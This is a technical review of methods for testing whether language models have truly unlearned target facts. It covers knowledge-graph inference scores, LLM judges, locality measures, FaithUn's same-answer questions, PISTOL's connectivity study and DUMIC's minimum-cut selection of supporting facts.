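If the judge gives 5 before and 3 after, the effectiveness for that target is (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. A score of 1 means that the target can no longer be inferred, 0 means no change, and a negative score means that the target has become easier to infer. For the direct version of the score, the judge sees only the target triple and its confidence.

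The formula doesn't record whether a target's rating has fallen below 3. A fall from 5 to 3 scores 0.4, although the judge's rating still means the target is a reasonable inference, while a fall from 3 to 2 scores only 0.33, although the target now counts as safe. Reporting the share of targets rated below 3 would therefore help, and would be closer to the original definition, which uses a threshold γ.

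### Direct and graph-based scores

For each model, the experiment used 200 target facts chosen from those the model confidently affirmed. The five unlearning methods were gradient ascent, NPO, gradient ascent with a retain term, SCRUB, and random labels, which trains the model on random words in place of the right answer. The experiment ran each method both on all parameters and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest. It ran each of these versions with the targets written as plain sentences and again with them written as Yes/No/Unknown questions. With two models, this makes 40 settings.

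The table lists nine of them. Local consistency is the share of 2,000 neighbouring facts on which the model gives the same answer before and after unlearning.

| Model and training format | Method | Direct score | Graph-based score | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, questions | NPO, LoRA | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
| Llama, questions | SCRUB, all parameters | 0.959 | 0.658 | 0.145 |
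| Llama, questions | Gradient ascent with retain term, all parameters | 0.956 | 0.904 | 0.175 |
| Llama, questions | Gradient ascent with retain term, LoRA | 0.433 | 0.324 | 0.993 |
| Llama, sentences | SCRUB, LoRA | 0.211 | 0.033 | 0.997 |
| Qwen, questions | SCRUB, all parameters | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.607 |
| Qwen, questions | Gradient ascent, LoRA | 0.474 | 0.289 | 0.929 |
| Qwen, sentences | Gradient ascent with retain term, all parameters | 0.702 | 0.534 | 0.848 |
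| Qwen, sentences | Gradient ascent, all parameters | −0.020 | −0.093 | 0.964 |

NPO with LoRA is the most convincing success. It kept 94% of the neighbouring answers, and its graph-based score was only about 0.1 below its direct score. SCRUB on all parameters has a higher direct score, 0.959, but it changed more than 85% of the neighbouring answers. Its graph-based score was still only 0.658, so even a badly damaged model can affirm enough facts for the judge to infer the target fact. Every setting with a graph-based score above 0.6 had a local consistency below 0.74.

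The graph-based score is lower than the direct score in all 40 settings. The design makes this almost inevitable, because the graph-based version shows the judge the same target plus any other evidence, and more evidence can hardly make a target harder to infer. The size of the gap is more informative. It averages about 0.09 and is largest, at 0.30, for SCRUB applied to all of Llama's parameters.

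Wei and colleagues report the gap as a percentage of the direct score and find that it exceeds 30% in more than half of the settings. These percentages are not very informative when the direct score is near zero. For example, the score for gradient ascent on Qwen with sentences fell from −0.020 to −0.093, which they report as a 365% drop, although the method had removed nothing. The direct score was below 0.2 in 23 of the 40 settings. In the 12 settings where it was at least 0.5, and unlearning had clearly had an effect, the drop exceeded 30% only once. The results support the claim that existing tests overestimate unlearning, but the typical error is closer to a tenth of the scale than a third.

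When training used sentences, no method achieved a graph-based score above 0.08 on Llama. Training on questions produced much higher scores, but the questions have the same Yes/No/Unknown form as the probes, so a model can learn to avoid "Yes" in general. The model trained by gradient ascent with a retain term seems to have done roughly this, since its local consistency was 0.175 and less than 1% of the triples in its original supporting subgraphs survived. Wei and colleagues similarly say that question-based training targets particular outputs and can damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

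### How much weak facts matter

The paper's most distinctive claim is that facts the model holds with low confidence can still be used to infer the target. When Wei and colleagues lowered the entropy threshold, so that only more confident triples entered the subgraph, the effectiveness score rose. A tester who ignores uncertain facts would therefore overestimate how well unlearning had worked.

The measurement itself may cause part of this increase. Unlearning tends to raise the entropy of nearby facts as well as the target's, so a strict threshold removes more triples from the subgraph after unlearning than before. For example, a threshold of 0.5 would remove a triple whose entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.51, although the model still gives Yes a probability of about 90%. The experiment does show that the score depends on the threshold, and that a strict threshold can make a fact look forgotten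 when the model still mostly affirms it.

### Brookfield Place

The paper's main example is the triple (B+H Architects, created, Brookfield Place), about an office complex in Toronto. Its entropy rose from 0.252 to 1.127 during unlearning, so it no longer passed the filter. Two other triples stayed in the subgraph:

- (B+H Architects, is known for, Brookfield Office Properties), whose entropy rose from 0.134 to 0.512
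- (Brookfield Office Properties, owns, Brookfield Place), whose entropy rose from 0.110 to 0.441.

Wei and colleagues report that the judge could still infer the target from these two facts, but the facts don't imply it. An architecture firm may be known for its work for a property company without having designed every building the company owns, and the company may have bought the complex from someone else. The same two facts would support the claim that B+H created any other building the company owns, including those B+H had nothing to do with.

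Supporting facts that the model only partly believes can still allow a good guess. For example, someone who wants to know which architects worked on Brookfield Place, and has found one firm closely linked with the owner, would try that firm first. As with strict deduction, whether this counts as a failure of unlearning depends on the purpose of the unlearning request. A guess that is likely to be right can do some of the same harm to privacy as a proof, but it is weak evidence that the model has kept the fact if the same reasoning would also link the firm to a building it didn't work on.

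It is also unclear how thoroughly the model had forgotten the target. The filter rejects a triple when the answers are spread out, even if Yes is still much more likely than the other answers. With an entropy of 1.127, the probability of Yes can be up to 72%.

The paper gives four more examples of this kind, and they involve quite different inferences:

- That the footballer Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C. follows from the triple saying that he worked there.
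- That Robyn Miller worked at the games company Cyan Worlds follows from the triple saying that he edited it.
- That Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place follows from two triples, one saying that it owns Brookfield Office Properties and the other that this company owns the complex.
- That Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County follows from its having a neighbour there.

The first two hardly involve reasoning, since the remaining triple nearly restates the target. A sentence-level test with enough different wordings would catch them. The third is a two-step inference, and the fourth is another guess, because towns near a county line often have neighbours on the other side. The overall score combines all of these, so the gap between direct and graph-based scores reflects remaining rewordings of the target as well as the model's remaining ability to infer it.

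### Checking the judge

Wei and colleagues checked o4-mini, the judge, on 50 targets. They read its explanations and found that in every case it had reasoned only from the triples it was given. They then randomly deleted some triples to vary how much support each target had, and compared the average of three ratings by o4-mini with the average of ratings from three PhD students who had the same instructions. They report a strong correlation between the two averages.

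The judge and the human annotators both made serious mistakes in the cases where they disagreed. In one case, the target fact was that Gmina Cybinka, a Polish district, is in Słubice County. The subgraph's 47 triples included the target itself, with an entropy of 0.011. The judge scored the case 5, but the annotators scored it 0 because they overlooked that triple. Large subgraphs of 50 to 100 triples were a common cause of such errors.

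The judge's typical mistake was to miss a path with several steps. For the target fact that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina, it found no valid path and gave a score of 1. Human raters gave a 4, because the subgraph put Mooresville in Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County in Pineville, and Pineville in Iredell County. That path reaches a true conclusion through false statements (for example, Pineville is a town in Mecklenburg County), but the raters correctly followed the instructions to treat all triples as true. The judge also put two of the entropies in the wrong confidence bands.

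One missed path can greatly change the result for a target. If the rating before unlearning had been 5, the human rating of 4 would give an effectiveness of 0.2, and the judge's rating of 1 would give 0.8. These errors probably don't cancel out, because the judge is more likely to miss a path after unlearning than before. Before unlearning, the subgraph normally contains the target itself, which is easy to spot. Afterwards, the judge may have to find a path of two or three steps among dozens of triples. Missing it would make the judge rate the target too low, and unlearning would look more effective than it was. The judge's acceptance of weak evidence, as with Brookfield Place, has the opposite effect, and it's hard to say which effect is larger.

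The check on outside knowledge may also miss some of its influence, since the judge's written explanation might cite nothing but the given triples even if what it already knows affected the score. All the targets are true facts from a public collection, and a judge that has learned who designed Brookfield Place may give a weak argument a higher score because it supports the right answer. Testers could check for this by replacing the names with invented ones, or by giving the judge the same triples with a false target, and comparing the ratings.

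Fifty targets is also a small sample for an experiment with 200 targets in each of 40 settings, or 8,000 subgraphs to rate after unlearning. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, compared its judge with five experts on 1,080 items and repeated the scoring with a second judge. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) used three judges from different model generations, a fourth to break ties, and four human validators. Those judges had an easier task, though, because they assessed individual answers and didn't have to search a graph for a chain of reasoning.

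### Facts outside the reference graph

The judge can only consider what the search has found. If an entity isn't in YAGO3-10, or is too far from the others, no path through it can enter the subgraph. The search also misses any clue that doesn't fit one of the 37 relations, which would include most signs that someone is a chief executive. The framework is motivated by the fact that clues are varied and hard to list in advance, but it collects only clues that fit a fixed list. The exact list is also uncertain, because the set presented as complete in the appendix omits "created" and "owns", which the Brookfield Place example uses.

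Supporting facts the search misses make unlearning look more successful, because the judge sees less support than a real attacker could gather. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a real attacker might reason better than either the judge or the students. Wang and colleagues later found that names decoded from inside a model add many verified paths. This suggests that searches can easily miss a lot, although their study tested different models and a different subject.

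### The objection from GONE

Dahal and colleagues present GONE's lack of a "stochastic LLM judge" as an advantage. Their criticism of such judges is partly fair. A judge can rate the same subgraph differently on different days, whereas GONE's ROUGE-L scores are the same every time. If the company behind the judge withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the measurement.

A repeatable score can still be wrong. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) compared ROUGE-L with human judgments on 360 queries and found that they agreed poorly, while a language-model judge nearly matched the humans. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) also replaces "brittle ROUGE-style matching" with a judge. ROUGE's weakness matters less for GONE than for benchmarks with long answers, because most of GONE's answers are short names. The judge results support Wei and colleagues only indirectly, because deciding whether an answer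 is correct is much simpler than deciding whether a target follows from 50 triples. *Unlearning That Lasts* says that an earlier study, apparently the one by Wei and colleagues, used o4-mini for knowledge-graph unlearning without examining the judge's reliability. That seems too harsh given the check on 50 targets, though the check was brief.

The better reply to Dahal and colleagues is that GONE's forward tests and this backward test measure different things. Word overlap can score a single answer, but it can't measure what someone could infer from many answers together. Assessing that inference requires fixed rules, which miss most of the clues, human raters, who overlook things in long lists, or a language model. Randomness is the easier part of the problem because testers can average several ratings, but averaging doesn't help with paths that the judge consistently misses.

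Wang and colleagues, who share several authors with the earlier paper, have since given the judge a smaller role. It decides only whether the facts on a path support the target, and it does this for paths found in the original model. After unlearning, the tester measures the model's confidence in each fact again and takes the lowest value as the confidence of the whole path:

confidence of path P = min over facts t in P of u(t).

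Unlearning succeeds if this value for every path and the confidence in the target are all at most γ. The judge's verdicts stay the same before and after unlearning, so random changes in its ratings can't affect the comparison. The drawback is that a path now counts either fully or not at all. If the judge accepted the Brookfield Place path, the guess about the architects would count as much as a strict deduction from facts with the same confidence levels.

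## Measuring damage to facts that should remain

In one setting, Wei and colleagues used SCRUB to update all the parameters of Llama-3-8B. Afterwards the model changed more than 85% of its answers about facts near the targets, perhaps partly because it had learned to avoid "Yes". Two general benchmarks did not show this damage. The model's score rose from 0.633 to 0.638 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and from 0.567 to 0.572 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Qian and colleagues measure lost usefulness only with BIG-Bench Hard, so they could miss damage of this kind.

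A knowledge graph lets testers choose which facts that should remain to check, based on how they connect to the target fact. If the target is that Kubrick directed *The Shining*, they can ask about the same film (who composed the music), the same director (who made *Barry Lyndon*) or the same relation elsewhere (who directed *Alien*). A method that damages everything about the film would do badly on the music question, while one that suppresses Kubrick's name would do badly on the *Barry Lyndon* question. Each benchmark chooses differently, so locality scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

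### GONE's retain set

Dahal and colleagues only check facts that share the target's head. For each target they apply three rules:

- The relation must be of a different kind from the target's. If the target is Einstein's Nobel Prize, they may keep his place of birth but not where he received the award. For films, the permitted relations include genre, composer and director of photography. They exclude relations that appear in their chain questions, such as citizenship.
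- The tail entities of the two facts must have no direct link.
- A search of the graph must find no path between the two tails within three hops.

The rules are meant to leave only facts that nobody could use to infer the target. However, the two facts share a head, so their tails are always two steps apart through that head. The search must therefore skip the head or follow arrows in one direction only. The definition doesn't specify which, and the choice could determine whether a fact is included. For example, John Alcott was director of photography on *The Shining* and *Barry Lyndon*, and Kubrick directed both. A search that can follow arrows backwards finds the path from Alcott through *Barry Lyndon* to Kubrick, and so excludes the fact about Alcott's work on *The Shining*. A forward-only search may miss that path and include the fact, even though it makes Kubrick a good guess.

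Facts that are far apart in the graph could still have similar representations inside the model. To check this, Dahal and colleagues compared the model's internal states for retained and target facts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean similarity was 0.55, with 30.8% of pairs below 0.5 and only 1.6% above 0.8. They conclude that the model's representations reflect distance in the graph. But they give no figure for facts that their rules rejected, so it is hard to say whether 0.55 is low.

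They also sorted the retained facts by similarity to the targets. After unlearning, the average probability of the right answer was 0.85 in the least similar quarter (mean similarity 0.48) and 0.75 in the most similar quarter (mean similarity 0.61). This suggests that unlearning does more damage to facts that are more similar to the targets inside the model. The comparison provides little evidence about graph distance, because every fact in it had already passed the distance rule. The most similar quarter may also have started with lower probabilities.

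A lemma in the paper explains why similar facts suffer. Let z_i and z_j be the model's representations of the target and another fact, Δz_i and Δz_j their shifts during unlearning, Δθ the change in parameters, and L a constant that limits how differently nearby representations can respond. Then, approximately,

‖Δz_j‖ ≥ ‖Δz_i‖ − L‖z_j − z_i‖‖Δθ‖.

If the target moves by 1 and L‖Δθ‖ is 2, a fact at distance 0.2 must move by at least 0.6. At distance 1, the lower bound is −1, which every shift satisfies. Dahal and colleagues also use the lemma to argue that distant facts are fairly safe, but it only sets a minimum shift for close facts and doesn't limit how far distant ones can move.

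*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that graph distance is enough. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions stores them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. An update aimed at one entity then also shifts the representation of any entity that overlaps with it. Two entities could overlap even if no short path in Wikidata connects them.

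GONE's locality score is the average ROUGE-L on the retained facts. Oddly, it often rises after unlearning. NPO raised it from 0.728 to 0.938 on Llama, though NPO trains only on the facts to be forgotten and has no obvious way to teach the model anything else. Perhaps the answers changed in form and matched the reference wording better. In that case the score measures style as well as knowledge, and better formatting could mask some real losses of knowledge.

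The results for NEDS, which trains the model to keep ten neighbours of each target, show how much the choice of test facts can matter. On Llama, NEDS lowered GONE's locality only from 0.728 to 0.698. On RWKU, whose neighbouring facts come from Wikipedia hyperlinks, it lowered the neighbour score from 90.7 to 57.7, while NPO with LoRA kept it at 86.7. Dahal and colleagues explain that RWKU's neighbours are often entangled with the target. But the retained examples on RWKU also came from tests of general ability, so the choice of test facts may not account for all of the difference.

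### Neighbours outside the supporting subgraph

Wei and colleagues check facts much closer to the target. Their local consistency score covers triples within three hops of the target's head or tail in YAGO3-10, except those in its supporting subgraph. The score compares the model's answers before and after unlearning, which avoids some of GONE's problems with wording. A change from No to Yes counts as damage, so the score also catches false beliefs that unlearning introduces. However, a fact the model never learned counts as preserved if the answer stays at Unknown.

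This measure also affects the published unlearning scores, because it determines when training stops. Wei and colleagues report results from the last epoch with local consistency above 0.8, or from the epoch with the highest consistency if none exceeds 0.8. With a different sample of neighbours, they might have stopped at a different epoch and reported a different amount of forgetting.

### Facts that share the target's answer

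An unlearning method can make "Stanley Kubrick" an unlikely answer to every question, including those where it is correct. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FaithUn*, call this shortcut unlearning. They test for it with questions about other people that have the same answer as the target question. A model made to forget that Tom Cruise is a US citizen, for example, should still know that Andy Warhol was one.

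The benchmark covers 200 people from a ranking of the most famous and uses 19 Wikidata relations. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions, which include 664 base questions, 1,992 reworded ones, 1,714 two-hop questions and 4,671 same-answer questions. Crowd workers found no errors in a sample of 800.

In the main experiment, 5% of the base questions are targets, 10% are retained examples for training and 70% are unseen test facts. Only 33 of the 664 base questions are targets, so each one changes target accuracy by about three percentage points. The methods train on plain questions, but the test offers the correct answer alongside two wrong ones, so guessing gives 33%. Training stops once accuracy on the targets falls to 33%, which makes the damage easier to compare between methods.

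The multi-hop score is

((100 − accuracy on chains with a forgotten fact) + accuracy on other chains) / 2,

and the total is the average of four numbers: 100 minus reworded accuracy, test accuracy, same-answer accuracy and the multi-hop score. Yang and colleagues give no total for the untreated models, but it follows from the same formula and appears in the table. Apart from reworded accuracy, higher is better.

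| Model and method | Reworded | Test facts | Same answer | Multi-hop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, untreated | 81.8 | 86.0 | 79.6 | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.0 | 48.9 | 37.2 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 34.0 | 77.6 | 66.5 | 53.2 | 65.8 |
| DPO towards a refusal | 41.8 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 49.7 | 60.1 |
| DPO towards a wrong answer | 37.0 | 65.0 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 58.1 |
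| NPO | 38.7 | 60.8 | 52.8 | 49.5 | 56.1 |
| RMU | 46.1 | 79.0 | 67.7 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| KLUE | 36.7 | 83.0 | 74.7 | 58.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, untreated | 90.9 | 87.3 | 85.7 | 50.6 | 58.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 35.4 | 54.5 | 39.2 | 52.5 | 52.7 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 48.1 | 68.2 | 57.7 | 53.9 | 57.9 |
| DPO towards a refusal | 46.8 | 69.7 | 55.9 | 54.0 | 58.2 |
| DPO towards a wrong answer | 36.0 | 64.9 | 43.2 | 51.6 | 55.9 |
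| KLUE | 45.8 | 77.6 | 65.1 | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B, untreated | 91.9 | 89.9 | 86.6 | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.3 | 40.5 | 30.6 | 50.5 | 48.1 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 45.5 | 83.8 | 68.5 | 50.7 | 64.4 |
| DPO towards a refusal | 41.4 | 75.3 | 59.7 | 47.0 | 60.2 |
| DPO towards a wrong answer | 36.4 | 63.2 | 43.1 | 55.5 | 56.3 |
| KLUE | 40.4 | 89.8 | 81.5 | 60.5 | 72.9 |

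(RMU unlearns by disturbing the model's internal representations of the targets.)

In 16 of the 17 treated models, accuracy fell further on same-answer questions than on the test facts. On Gemma-2 9B, gradient ascent with a retain term lowered accuracy by 6 points on the test facts and 18 points on same-answer questions, so a tester who used only the test facts would have seen a third of the damage. After plain gradient ascent, the same model scored below chance on same-answer questions, as one would expect if it had learned to avoid the answers altogether.

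The total is less useful, because an untreated model gets 58.1, more than gradient ascent gets on any of the three models. The multi-hop part adds little to the total's usefulness, since an untreated model and one that guesses every answer both get about 50 on it. On three-hop questions, none of the four methods Yang and colleagues tried beat the untreated Gemma-2 2B.

KLUE, their own method, changes only the 5% of feed-forward neurons that seem most specific to the target. It measures how much a neuron contributes to the right answer after the real question, then subtracts ten times its average contribution to that answer after five random questions:

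score = contribution(real question) − 10 × average contribution(random questions).

A neuron that promotes "United States" after any question therefore gets a low score, and KLUE does not change it. On Gemma-2 2B, removing the subtraction lowered same-answer accuracy from 74.7 to 67.6. KLUE also stops training on a question once the model fails it, and removing that rule lowered accuracy to 63.0. Overtraining may therefore cause as much of this damage as choosing the wrong neurons. Larger requests also do more damage. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of targets from 1% to 10%, test accuracy after gradient ascent fell from 77.8 to 28.0.

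### How the density of links affects forgetting

In Wikidata, well-connected entities are also famous, so it is hard to tell whether an entity's links or its fame make a fact about it difficult to remove. To study links in a controlled setting, *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses invented graphs built with a tool called PISTOL. The nodes are companies and people with random names, such as Empblq LLC, and each edge is a sales or employment contract with 20 question-answer pairs about its terms.

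Their first graph has 24 nodes and 20 contracts. They measure how connected a contract is by adding the number of contracts each party has signed and subtracting 1, so as not to count the shared contract twice. Company A has eight contracts, B has seven and C has one, which gives 14 for the contract between A and B and 8 for the one between A and C. They then unlearned each in turn and calculated

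deviation = 100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²),

where F and R are the ROUGE-1 scores on the forgotten and retained contracts. Zero is ideal.

| Method | Llama2-7B, AB / AC | Mistral-7B, AB / AC | Gemma-7B, AB / AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 54.4 / 33.1 | 35.8 / 21.4 | 57.6 / 50.9 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 65.6 / 29.4 | 36.0 / 26.4 | 35.5 / 32.7 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 70.3 / 54.6 | 66.8 / 74.0 | 73.5 / 60.3 |
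| DPO | 31.6 / 25.1 | 19.3 / 11.5 | 28.9 / 26.3 |
| NPO | 39.8 / 37.8 | 36.1 / 31.5 | 39.4 / 38.4 |

The better-connected contract scores worse in 13 of 15 comparisons, and the effect is large for gradient ascent on Llama. Qiu and colleagues say it always scores worse, but gradient ascent with the KL term on Mistral is an exception. NPO on Gemma is probably another, because its published values of F and R give a deviation of 36.3 for AB, not 39.4.

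Most of it comes from incomplete forgetting. On Llama, gradient ascent with a retain term left F at 0.654 for AB and 0.283 for AC. The retained score R was lower for AB in 11 of the 15 comparisons, but never by more than 0.09. These differences may understate the damage, because Qiu and colleagues chose learning rates that kept R above a threshold. R also averages over all the retained contracts, including those unrelated to A or B.

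To vary density more widely, they built three groups of ten companies, with 9, 21 and 45 contracts respectively. They report that unlearning gets harder as density rises, and that better-connected facts from pre-training are also harder to unlearn. They also find that unlearning contracts of one kind often harms other contracts of that kind more than it harms the rest. Adding relationships between TOFU's invented authors made much less difference. Forgetting a well-connected author raised the deviation by only 1.9 to 5.9 points.

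Nobody could deduce the terms of one contract from another, so links seem to make facts harder to remove even when they allow no deduction. Repetition could explain this, because a company with eight contracts is also named in eight times as many training questions as a company with one.

Later work is consistent with the finding about similar facts. In EDU-RELAT, gradient ascent damaged family facts more than biographical ones, and FaithUn found extra damage where facts share an answer. But none of EDU-RELAT, FaithUn or GONE varies the density of links while holding everything else constant, so PISTOL remains the most direct evidence on density.

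### When a neighbour is also a supporting fact

Deep unlearning requires the model to lose some facts near the target, while locality tests penalise such losses. One of FaithUn's own examples shows the conflict. The target is who Charles III's mother is, and the same-answer question asks for the mother of Prince Andrew. Suppose the model knows four facts:

1. (Charles III, mother, Elizabeth II), the target
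2. (Prince Andrew, mother, Elizabeth II)
3. (Charles III, sibling, Prince Andrew)
4. (Charles III, place of birth, Buckingham Palace)

Facts 2 and 3 together imply the target, given a rule that these siblings have the same mother.

| Facts the model loses | Can someone deduce the target? | FaithUn's same-answer question | Wei's local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Passes | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | No | Fails | 1 |
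| 1 and 3 | No | Passes | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | No | Fails | 1 |

A model that loses only the target passes FaithUn and fails the test for deep unlearning. If it also loses fact 2, it fails FaithUn and passes the deep unlearning test. If it loses fact 3 instead of fact 2, it passes both, but only because "sibling" isn't among FaithUn's 19 relations, so FaithUn has no question about that fact. Under Yang and colleagues' formal definition, losing any fact other than the target is a failure. They call this "superficial unlearning", the same term they use for failing to remove connected knowledge. Whenever the target follows from other facts the model knows, no model can satisfy both their definition and the one for deep unlearning.

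Wei's measure avoids the conflict by excluding facts 2 and 3, which both belong to the supporting subgraph, but it therefore can't detect that the model in the last row has lost one more fact than necessary. The accuracy measure in EDU-RELAT can, because it exempts only one minimal set.

Wei and colleagues also report the conflict, saying that the supporting subgraph stays largely intact when local consistency is at least 0.8. That is mostly true of Qwen, but on Llama, ten settings with local consistency above 0.8 kept fewer than half of the original supporting triples. NPO with LoRA, trained on questions, kept 94% of the neighbouring answers and only 6% of the supporting triples, so a method can sometimes remove the support and spare the other neighbours. Removing most of the support may still not be enough, because the target can be inferred from a single remaining path. Gradient ascent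 with LoRA, trained on sentences, left only 23% of the supporting triples, yet its graph-based effectiveness was just 0.059.

A test needs to state first whether it counts deduction as a failure. If it doesn't, all the neighbours should stay, including facts 2 and 3. If it does, the testers should find the minimal deep unlearning sets before unlearning and protect only the facts that belong to none of them:

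protected = K \ (union of all minimal sets U*).

The minimal sets of facts here are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, so only fact 4 is fully protected. The model may lose either fact 2 or fact 3 without penalty, but losing both should count as damage.

To preserve what the model knows about Prince Andrew, the testers might also protect fact 2 and require the model to lose fact 3. If they protected both, no model could pass, and they should report that target separately instead of blaming the unlearning method. In dense graphs such as families, most nearby facts may support the target. The testers could then fully protect only a few of them, and a high locality score would be weak evidence that the facts closest to the target were undamaged.

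## Choosing which supporting facts to remove with the target

If people can recover a forgotten fact from supporting facts, removing the right supporting facts as well should prevent this. Wang and colleagues tested this idea with DUMIC, a method they published in September 2026. It looks for facts from which someone could infer the target, then trains the model to forget the target and just enough of those facts to block the inference.

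DUMIC finds these facts by searching outward from the target's head, using names in the model's replies and names decoded from an intermediate layer. The decoding technique, called the Jacobian lens, adds at most three names for each of the first three facts in a reply. At the last permitted step, the researchers ask only whether the current entity links to the target's tail, which saves many queries. The search averaged 80 seconds per target on Qwen3.5-27B and 158 seconds on Gemma4-31B.

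A path of links from head to tail may be irrelevant to the target, so Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the relevance of each one. The researchers also drop facts that the original model can't pick out in a multiple-choice question. These checks removed 22% of the candidate paths on Qwen and 48% on Gemma.

### The cheapest cut

The remaining paths form a small graph for each target. A cut is a set of facts whose removal leaves no path from head to tail. DUMIC gives each fact a weight equal to the model's confidence in it and picks the cut with the lowest total weight.

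Suppose the target is that Fred Weasley's mother is Molly Weasley, and the search finds two paths:

- Fred's father is Arthur (confidence 0.7), and Arthur's wife is Molly (0.8).
- Fred's brother is Ron (0.6), Ron's father is Arthur (0.9), and Arthur's wife is Molly (0.8).

| Facts removed with the target | Cost | Are both paths broken? |
|---|---|---|
| Fred's father | 0.7 | No, the path through Ron remains |
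| Arthur's wife | 0.8 | Yes |
| Fred's father and Fred's brother | 1.3 | Yes |
| Fred's father and Ron's father | 1.6 | Yes |

DUMIC minimises the total confidence of the facts it removes, which can mean removing more facts than necessary. Here the paths share their last link, so it removes only the fact about Arthur's wife. If the model's confidence in the facts about Fred's father and Fred's brother were 0.4 and 0.3, their total would be 0.7, and DUMIC would remove those two instead.

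Confidence is a rough measure of how much harm removing a fact does. It is reasonable to treat removing a fact the model has little confidence in as a small loss, but this measure gives trivia the same weight as a fact that many others depend on if the model is equally confident in both. The cut also tends to remove links shared by several paths, which are probably useful for answering many other questions. For example, losing the fact that Arthur and Molly are married would make the model less useful to anyone asking about the Weasleys.

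A minimum cut can also remove more facts than necessary. When two approved paths cross at an entity, the graph also contains routes that combine part of one path with part of the other. The cut breaks these routes too, although the judge may never have evaluated them. But standard algorithms find a minimum cut quickly, whereas finding the smallest set of facts to remove when only the approved paths need to be broken can be as hard as the vertex cover problem.

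### The test on Harry Potter

For each model, Wang and colleagues chose as targets the 100 facts in their Harry Potter graph with the most supporting paths. They compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact found, and the targets with a cut, which is a set of supporting facts whose removal breaks every path found. These sets had 100, 616 and 236 examples for Qwen, and 100, 639 and 232 for Gemma. The cut for Qwen broke all 2,618 paths by removing only 136 supporting facts.

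The forgetting score is calculated from supporting paths in the reference graph, so it also covers paths that DUMIC's search missed. A path scores 1 if the unlearned model gets any of its facts wrong or answers "Unknown" for any of them. Otherwise, the score is the relative fall in the path's confidence, which is the lowest confidence among its facts. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 scores 0.25. Local consistency again measures the damage, this time on 30 facts near each target.

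The table shows results for training on all parameters. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that adjusts for answer length and doesn't need the original model for comparison.

| Model and method | Forgetting: target only | All support | Cut | Local consistency: target only | All support | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.707 | 0.745 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.794 | 0.965 | 0.926 | 0.889 | 0.647 | 0.777 |
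| Qwen, SimNPO | 0.806 | 0.946 | 0.905 | 0.854 | 0.652 | 0.780 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent with retain term | 0.839 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.873 | 0.742 | 0.781 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain term | 0.555 | 0.947 | 0.883 | 0.948 | 0.613 | 0.891 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 | 1.000 | 0.690 | 0.888 | 0.000 | 0.905 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.568 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.897 | 0.000 | 0.900 |
| Gemma, SimNPO | 0.419 | 0.809 | 0.687 | 0.898 | 0.790 | 0.905 |
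| Gemma, gradient ascent with retain term | 0.107 | 0.208 | 0.491 | 0.976 | 0.940 | 0.948 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain term | 0.387 | 0.999 | 0.583 | 0.926 | 0.196 | 0.844 |

On Qwen, the cut produces nearly as much forgetting as removing all the supporting facts, and does less damage with every method. It still does more damage than removing only the targets, lowering local consistency by 0.06 to 0.14.

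On Gemma, removing all the support with gradient ascent or NPO severely damaged the model. Every nearby answer changed, and the model got none of the BIG-Bench Hard questions right. Its MMLU score fell only from 0.760 to 0.738 with gradient ascent and 0.732 with NPO, so severe damage was again hard to detect with a general benchmark. The cut avoided this collapse but broke far fewer paths than on Qwen, probably partly because the search had found only about half as many paths on Gemma as the reference graph contains.

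Four of the five methods score about 0.8 on Qwen when used to forget only the targets, so the supporting facts can't have stayed intact. One explanation is that a path breaks if the model loses any fact in it. If a path has three facts and the model independently loses each with a probability of 40%, the path breaks 78% of the time. The targets may also support one another, since they come from the most densely connected part of the graph.

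Some of the improvement from the cut comes from having more training examples. Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's target-only set to 236 examples, the same size as the set with the cut.

| Method on Qwen | 100 examples, target only | 236 examples, target only | 236 examples, with cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.799 | 0.871 | 0.926 |
| NPO | 0.794 | 0.893 | 0.926 |
| SimNPO | 0.806 | 0.869 | 0.905 |
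| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.839 | 0.871 | 0.936 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.555 | 0.716 | 0.883 |

The larger target-only set accounts for between a third and three quarters of the gain, depending on the method. It also kept more of the nearby answers than the cut did in all five cases. Choosing supporting facts helps by 0.03 to 0.17, but Wang and colleagues report no comparison with 136 supporting facts picked at random, so the experiment doesn't show that the cut chooses the right ones.

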